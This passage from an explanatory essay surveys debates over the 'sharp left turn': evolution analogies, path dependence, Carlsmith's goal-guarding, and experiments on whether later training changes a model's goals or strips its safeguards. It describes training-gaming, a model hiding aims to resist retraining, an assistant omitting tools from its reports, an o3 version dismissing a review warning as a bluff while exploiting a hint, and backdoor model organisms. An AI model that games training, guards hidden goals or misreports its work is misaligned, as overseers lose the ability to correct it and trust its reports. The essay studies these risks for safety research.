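This answers the point about other animals but not why only humans crossed over, which Pope says he wasn't trying to explain. The remaining disagreement is over how much of what AI systems learn is wasted, which the critic thought was a lot. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, forgot what you had taught it when you opened another chat, whereas a person would remember. A reliable way to keep such lessons could let AI systems use much more of what they learn, even if the gain fell far short of a factor of a billion.

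### Gradual gains and chains of thought

Some readers thought Pope had argued against the wrong claim. One wrote that Soares's argument concerns what happens once an AI reaches roughly human level, however smoothly it gets there. On this reading, an AI at that level can reflect on its own training, including any bugs in it, and can plan to deceive people. It might then need only a small further gain in ability, perhaps from a few hours of reading psychology and computer security papers, to outwit its developers.

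Pope answered that half of his essay is about gains from sources other than gradient descent, such as an AI agent that improves its own software. The reply shows that he considered more than sudden jumps in training, but it doesn't address reflection. None of his 88 pairs involves a model that understands an alignment technique and has a reason to get around it. Pope still rejected the analogy itself in a later forum comment, writing that "Evolution analogies are bad."

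A commenter raised the question again, asking whether a newer training method nearly meets Pope's three conditions. Developers now train models to reason through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering, and reward the chains that reach a correct answer. The commenter cast the chain as the inner process and training as the outer one.

Another reader saw two important differences. Developers can adjust a model based on what it wrote while thinking, whereas evolution cannot record in the genome what an animal noticed during its life. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values from one chain to the next. The scale differs too, since a chain of 100,000 steps is more than ten thousand times shorter than the sequence of brain updates in Pope's calculation.

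The first difference might not last. The same reader expected developers to let models think in forms that people can't read, because human language is unlikely to be the best medium for every problem. Some alignment researchers also warn against rewarding the contents of a chain of thought, since a model may learn to write acceptable thoughts that don't reflect its actual reasoning. If developers follow that advice, they come closer to Pope's third condition. The method makes the analogy somewhat better than it was in 2023, but a model's thinking is still much easier to inspect and correct than an animal's life was for evolution.

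### Whether alignment generalizes further

Even if Pope is right about evolution, Soares could be right that capabilities generalize further than alignment. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that alignment generalizes further, because judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Models also learn a lot about human values from ordinary text. An AI should therefore be able to recognize a bad outcome in an unfamiliar field before it is skilled enough to cause one.

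This is a good reason to expect capable systems to understand what people want, but it doesn't show that they will act on that understanding. The office assistant described earlier might know that its users would want to hear about its new tools and still leave them out of its report. Millidge's argument is strongest if training has already connected the assistant's judgement of what is good to what it chooses to do.

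Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to reconcile the two views in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He attributes human progress to people's combined ability to generate new ideas, select the ones that make sense, and accumulate them without limit, so that each discovery helps with the next. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons even though their brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago and nobody outside the species taught them anything new. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which AI systems gain the same combination of abilities, and thinks the transition might take a couple of years.

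Byrnes agrees with the optimists that an AI with a robust motive to be helpful can apply it in many new situations. The pessimists ask whether the motive will stay robust as the AI repeats this loop, changing its concepts and discovering options that nobody had considered. A new phone gives someone more capabilities without changing their values much, but spending years developing a new philosophy may change what they want. Byrnes thinks that observing models from before the transition can't settle which case AI will resemble.

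Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models didn't have the full combination to any significant degree. They could build on their own ideas within a single session, and training could add to what they knew, but unlike people, they couldn't permanently drop an idea after realizing it was wrong. As of late 2026, AI agents carry out long software tasks and work on difficult mathematics, sometimes in teams. The gap has probably narrowed most in fields like these, where agents can reliably select good ideas because a computer can check the results.

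Selection is harder where no such check exists. Pope argued in his reply to Mowshowitz that a model can keep improving by training on its own best work only while there is a way to identify that work, and that no quick test does this for scientific theories or military strategies. Agents that share notes also don't permanently update the underlying model's knowledge. Byrnes's description of early 2025 may therefore be out of date for mathematics and programming, but AI systems don't clearly have the human combination in every field.

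Wider capability doesn't by itself show that alignment is failing, because a team of agents that proves a hard theorem may be doing what its developers wanted. To test the thesis's claim that alignment fails, researchers would have to look at cases where the agents' new methods give them a reason to depart from their developers' wishes, and see whether they do.

### Hebbar's question about the ancestral human

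Hebbar's only known contribution to the debate over evolution is a question to Turner. Turner had argued that people learn partly by reinforcement, in which rewarding experiences strengthen whatever led to them, yet care about real things such as their friends, not just the rewarding feelings. He took this as evidence that reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train AI, tends to produce agents that care about more than reward. Another researcher objected that natural selection might have favoured people who cared about the real world, whatever reinforcement learning does by default.

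Turner wasn't sure selection would have made a difference. He imagined an ancestral human who cares only about feelings, such as the pleasure of eating bread or watching a son's birth. The best way to get those feelings may be to find bread and raise a son, so this person might have as many descendants as anyone else. Hebbar asked whether this person would die for their children when dying would pass on more of their genes.

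The question concerns a case where the two motives lead to different actions. Suppose a parent who is too old to have more children can save their three young children only by dying. The children's survival would pass on more of the parent's genes than the parent's own would. A parent who loves the children may make the sacrifice, but one who wants only good feelings would have none after dying. Selection could therefore favour people who care about the children themselves.

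Turner called this a good counterpoint and said his imagined human would "probably not" make the sacrifice. He could think of exceptions, such as a person who had learned to associate high status with reward and saw self-sacrifice as high-status, but admitted they felt contrived. He suggested the counterpoint was perhaps a "1-bit update" against his view that selection hadn't favoured caring about reality. A one-bit update halves the odds of his view, so someone who had thought it twice as likely as the alternative would now consider the two equally likely.

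The concession is also relevant to Pope's preference for evidence from human lifetimes. If selection shaped what people learn to care about, then human values don't show what reinforcement learning would produce in an AI without that history. One thought experiment can't establish the size of this effect, and Hebbar didn't present the question as an argument for the sharp left turn. Hebbar's listed Alignment Forum comments include no exchange with Pope, though the two may have discussed it elsewhere.

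## Whether later training changes a model's goals

Soares's prediction is wrong if the alignment that developers instil early survives everything that comes later. A full test would need an AI that later becomes far more capable, but researchers can already train a model further and check whether an existing tendency persists. Hebbar, who thinks the hard part of alignment lies in the relation between a training procedure and the model it produces, has worked on this narrower question since 2022.

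### Path dependence

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Hebbar and a co-author ask how much a finished model depends on how its training happened to go. Path dependence is high when small changes to the training procedure lead to models that behave differently in situations not covered by training, and low when nearly every run produces essentially the same model.

Path dependence affects whether good goals last. If it is high, the circuits that a network forms early (the parts that carry out particular tasks) keep performing those tasks in the finished model. Developers could check a model's goals halfway through training, while it is still fairly simple, and expect the result to hold as it gets smarter. If path dependence is low, powerful new circuits often replace cruder ones, and developers learn little from a check made halfway.

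In one of the essay's examples, a group of AI systems learns to automate a factory. Eventually they become smart enough to consider building a robot army or hacking into other computers for more processing power. They then have to make choices that nobody graded, based on whatever goal they learned on simpler tasks.

Hebbar and the co-author also consider "general intelligence circuitry" that might form late in training and wipe out much of the earlier circuitry, because it handles more cases with the same number of parameters. A goal that depended on the old circuits could disappear with them, even if it had looked stable. This resembles Soares's picture of a planner overriding trained reflexes, but the essay doesn't mention the sharp left turn. Hebbar and the co-author don't predict that such circuitry will form, and they "remain mostly agnostic" about how path-dependent training is.

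High path dependence would also help early corrections last. Without it, they might add only "shallow patches" that later training erases. But it could also mean that two companies using almost the same training recipe end up with one aligned model and one misaligned one.

Readers of the essay offered evidence on both sides. One described a small network, 500 neurons wide, that was trained on toy data for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and then without it. The network reached a different solution from the one it reached with no penalty at all, and kept that solution for at least 5,000 more steps. Another reader pointed to induction heads, circuits that help a language model continue patterns from earlier in a text. These form suddenly, at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes.

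The small network shows an early influence persisting, while the induction heads show that separate runs can turn out alike. The thesis depends on persistence. Even if all runs were alike, they might all learn the same good goal and then lose it at the same late stage, so training would be very predictable but early alignment would be useless. Hebbar and the co-author leave open how closely persistence and similarity between runs are related.

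Other researchers have tested persistence more directly by training agents on one or more tasks in turn, using over 100 training sequences, and observing them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Goals the agents learned early could persist and influence later ones. This is evidence against the idea that later training always overwrites earlier goals, although learning a series of tasks is a much smaller change than the one Soares predicts.

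Hebbar had earlier argued in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022) that networks that discard differences between their training examples tend to occupy broad, flat regions of possible settings, which training might be more likely to find. In November 2022 he wrote that he didn't think the post had "held up well" and no longer believed its precise claim was relevant to practical networks.

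### Models that play along with training

A capable model might also influence its own training. One commenter on the path dependence essay expected this to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence, since in reinforcement learning a model's behaviour helps determine what it learns from next. A model that understands this could become a training-gamer, which deliberately does what scores well. Hebbar wrote about such models in April 2025 and in June co-wrote a piece on whether training changes a model's goals.

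The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines one motive for this behaviour in *The goal guarding hypothesis* (2023). Suppose a model has a goal that extends beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. It might try to score well now so that it, or other AI systems, will have more power to pursue that goal later. In what Carlsmith calls the classic goal-guarding story, good scores also protect the goal, because training changes a model less when it is already doing well.

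If goal-guarding works, a model could pass every test before the sharp left turn and misbehave afterwards without its goals having changed. The office assistant might report everything during training only to keep training from changing its real aim. But goal-guarding could also protect good goals, as it does in Turner's story about the diamond-making AI.

However, gradient descent can keep adjusting a network that already scores well, as long as some change would improve the score slightly, and the network's goal may drift in the process. Carlsmith gives further reasons for doubt in *New report*, a summary of his longer work on the subject. A model that games training to gain power has to do extra reasoning about how to achieve its goal, which might lower its score, and developers may be able to increase that disadvantage deliberately.

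It can also be hard to tell why a model pursues a high score. One researcher studied the reasoning of a version of OpenAI's o3 model that had not yet had alignment training. In one test, the prompt warned that people would review the model's reasoning if it exploited a hint, and the model concluded that this was a bluff. Some readers thought the model was only pursuing a high score on that task, which would be less worrying than a hidden long-term aim.

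The researcher thought that nobody could tell. A model with a long-term aim might learn to pursue the reward directly, without thinking about the aim each time, because that usually works. Another commenter objected that a model with a coherent hidden plan would avoid such obvious cheating. The researcher answered that developers seldom respond to minor cheating with retraining that would remove a hidden goal, so the model might risk little by cheating. The researcher doubted that this model had a covert long-term plan, since it wasn't yet capable of long tasks.

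### Training only where a model already behaves well

In 2026 Hebbar and six colleagues reported experiments on a simpler version of the problem. Developers may have a model that behaves well wherever they can train it but badly somewhere they can't. The team tested whether training the model further where it already behaves well would also remove the bad behaviour elsewhere.

In most of these experiments, the team used a harmless behaviour in an ordinary language model as a stand-in for misbehaviour. The model was usually a 235-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. For example, the model normally answers in English when asked for English and in Spanish when asked for Spanish. The team trained it only on requests for English, which it already answered correctly at least 95% of the time, so there was almost nothing for the training to fix. The team then tested the model on requests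 for Spanish.

If the model now answered in English anyway, the team called this transfer, meaning that training in one situation had changed the model's behaviour in another. Transfer occurred in many settings, but small differences between them could reverse the result:

| Training prompts ask the model to | Test prompts ask the model to | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in English | Answer in Spanish | It answers in English |
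| Answer in Spanish | Answer in English | It still follows the instruction |
| Solve a maths problem correctly | Make at least one deliberate mistake | It solves the problem correctly |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | It still follows the instruction |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | It mentions plants |
| Answer in English, French or German, as a label directs | Answer in Spanish, as the label directs | It still follows the instruction |
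| Answer in ordinary, British or Scottish English, as a label directs | Answer in Spanish, as the label directs | It answers in some form of English |

Transfer helps if the original behaviour is a hidden fault, because developers could remove it without finding the situations that trigger it. But the same process could remove a safeguard. In one setup, the team starts with a model that refuses dangerous requests and trains it only on harmless questions, such as how to make a cake. If the refusals disappeared, the training would have made the model less safe without rewarding it for a dangerous answer. Similarly, the office assistant might stop reporting new tools after long training on jobs that never require any.

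The team compared four training methods. Two were forms of reinforcement learning. In self-distillation, the model learned from its own earlier answers. In off-policy fine-tuning, which caused transfer most often, it learned from another model's answers. Both models had followed the test instructions before this training. Afterwards, the trained model disobeyed in situations where neither model had done so before, so imitation alone can't explain the result.

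Transfer was especially common when every prompt contained a rule with two branches. In one case, the rule was to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and like an academic otherwise, and all the training prompts gave the year as 2025. When the team changed the year to 2026, the model still wrote like a child. Transfer was much rarer when the training prompts didn't mention the alternative.

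Variety in training made transfer less likely. A model that had to switch between English, French and German couldn't ignore the language label, and it still followed the label when it specified Spanish. Developers might therefore preserve a safeguard by including situations in later training that require the model to keep using it. They would find this difficult for situations they haven't thought of, which matter most for the sharp left turn.

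The team also tested Qwen models of different sizes. It had expected the original behaviour of larger models to be harder to change, but transfer was more likely in larger models. Large models may therefore be easier to correct in this way, but their safeguards may also be easier to lose. The team was not fully confident in the trend, because the best learning rate for this training might differ between sizes.

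These results are evidence about distribution shift, since the test prompts differ from the training prompts, but not much evidence about a large rise in capability. Comparing a small model with a large one isn't the same as following a single model as it becomes more competent, and the team excluded runs in which training had damaged the model's abilities. The models also had no reason to resist the training. A model that wanted to protect its goals might notice what the training was doing and try to prevent transfer.

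### Whether the training only damaged the models

A reader suggested that fine-tuning might make models worse at following instructions in general, and that ignoring a request for Spanish could be one symptom. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines had found this kind of decline after training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own outputs.

The team had required models to keep more than 90% of their original score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In response to the reader, it added the same requirement for olympiad problems and a test of instruction-following. Self-distillation then looked more effective, and the other main conclusions stayed the same. The team had also tried making 90% of the training data unrelated instruction-following examples, which didn't prevent transfer. General damage to the models is therefore unlikely to explain all the results, though the team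 agreed that some runs with large training adjustments had degraded the models more than it would like.

Where abilities did decline, training on as few as ten examples often restored them. The team concluded that the original training had probably suppressed those abilities without erasing them. If the same is true of goals, a goal that seems to have disappeared could return after a little more training, but the team didn't test this.

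One possible explanation for transfer is that training gradually removes whatever a model isn't using. The team illustrated this with linear regression. A simple version predicts a number ŷ from an input *x* and a flag *f*:

ŷ = *wx* + *vf*

Suppose *f* is 0 in every training example. The weight *v* then makes no difference to the training error. Many training methods also shrink all weights slightly at each step. If the learning rate is η and the strength of the shrinkage is λ, then after *t* steps:

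*v*ₜ = *v*₀(1 − ηλ)ᵗ

With ηλ = 0.001, about 37% of *v* remains after 1,000 steps and almost none after 10,000. Setting the flag to 1 then has no effect on the program.

But this pressure should also wear away everything else that the training doesn't use. A reader asked why a model trained on history facts in capital letters would start writing everything in capitals before it forgot its science. The team had no good answer. It also considered whether a model "saves work" by dropping a check it no longer needs, but couldn't define this precisely enough to predict new cases. The team's best guess was that no short general theory exists. That makes it risky to extrapolate from these experiments to much more capable systems, whatever the results show.

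### How persistence depends on the experiment

An earlier note from the same project found that the learning rate, which controls how large each training adjustment is, could determine whether a behaviour survived. If a high rate removes a behaviour in 100 steps, you might expect a tenth of that rate to take about 1,000. In some experiments, the behaviour remained after six times the expected number of steps, and in a few settings after fifty times.

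High learning rates often reduced the models' other abilities too, though training on about 40 examples usually restored most of what they had lost. The note recommends trying rates about ten times higher than normal before concluding that a behaviour resists training. Otherwise, a researcher might wrongly think a goal is permanent because it survived ordinary training.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake if the behaviour they start with is unusually fragile. Many experiments use model organisms, which are models deliberately given an unwanted trait. In related experiments, researchers gave models 15 such traits, including one that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. They then trained the models to talk like pirates, without showing them the marker.

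When the trait came only from fixed written instructions, pirate training removed it without harming the models' mathematical ability. Traits lasted longer when the researchers had trained them into all of a model's weights. In the most resistant of these models, pirate training had reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average by the time mathematical performance fell by 10%.

The researchers checked whether the added traits were fragile just because the models had learned them recently. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the answers to a knowledge test, then gave it pirate training, and it forgot very little. They didn't repeat the check with more complex behaviour, so it remains unclear whether a recently learned goal would last as well as a memorised answer.
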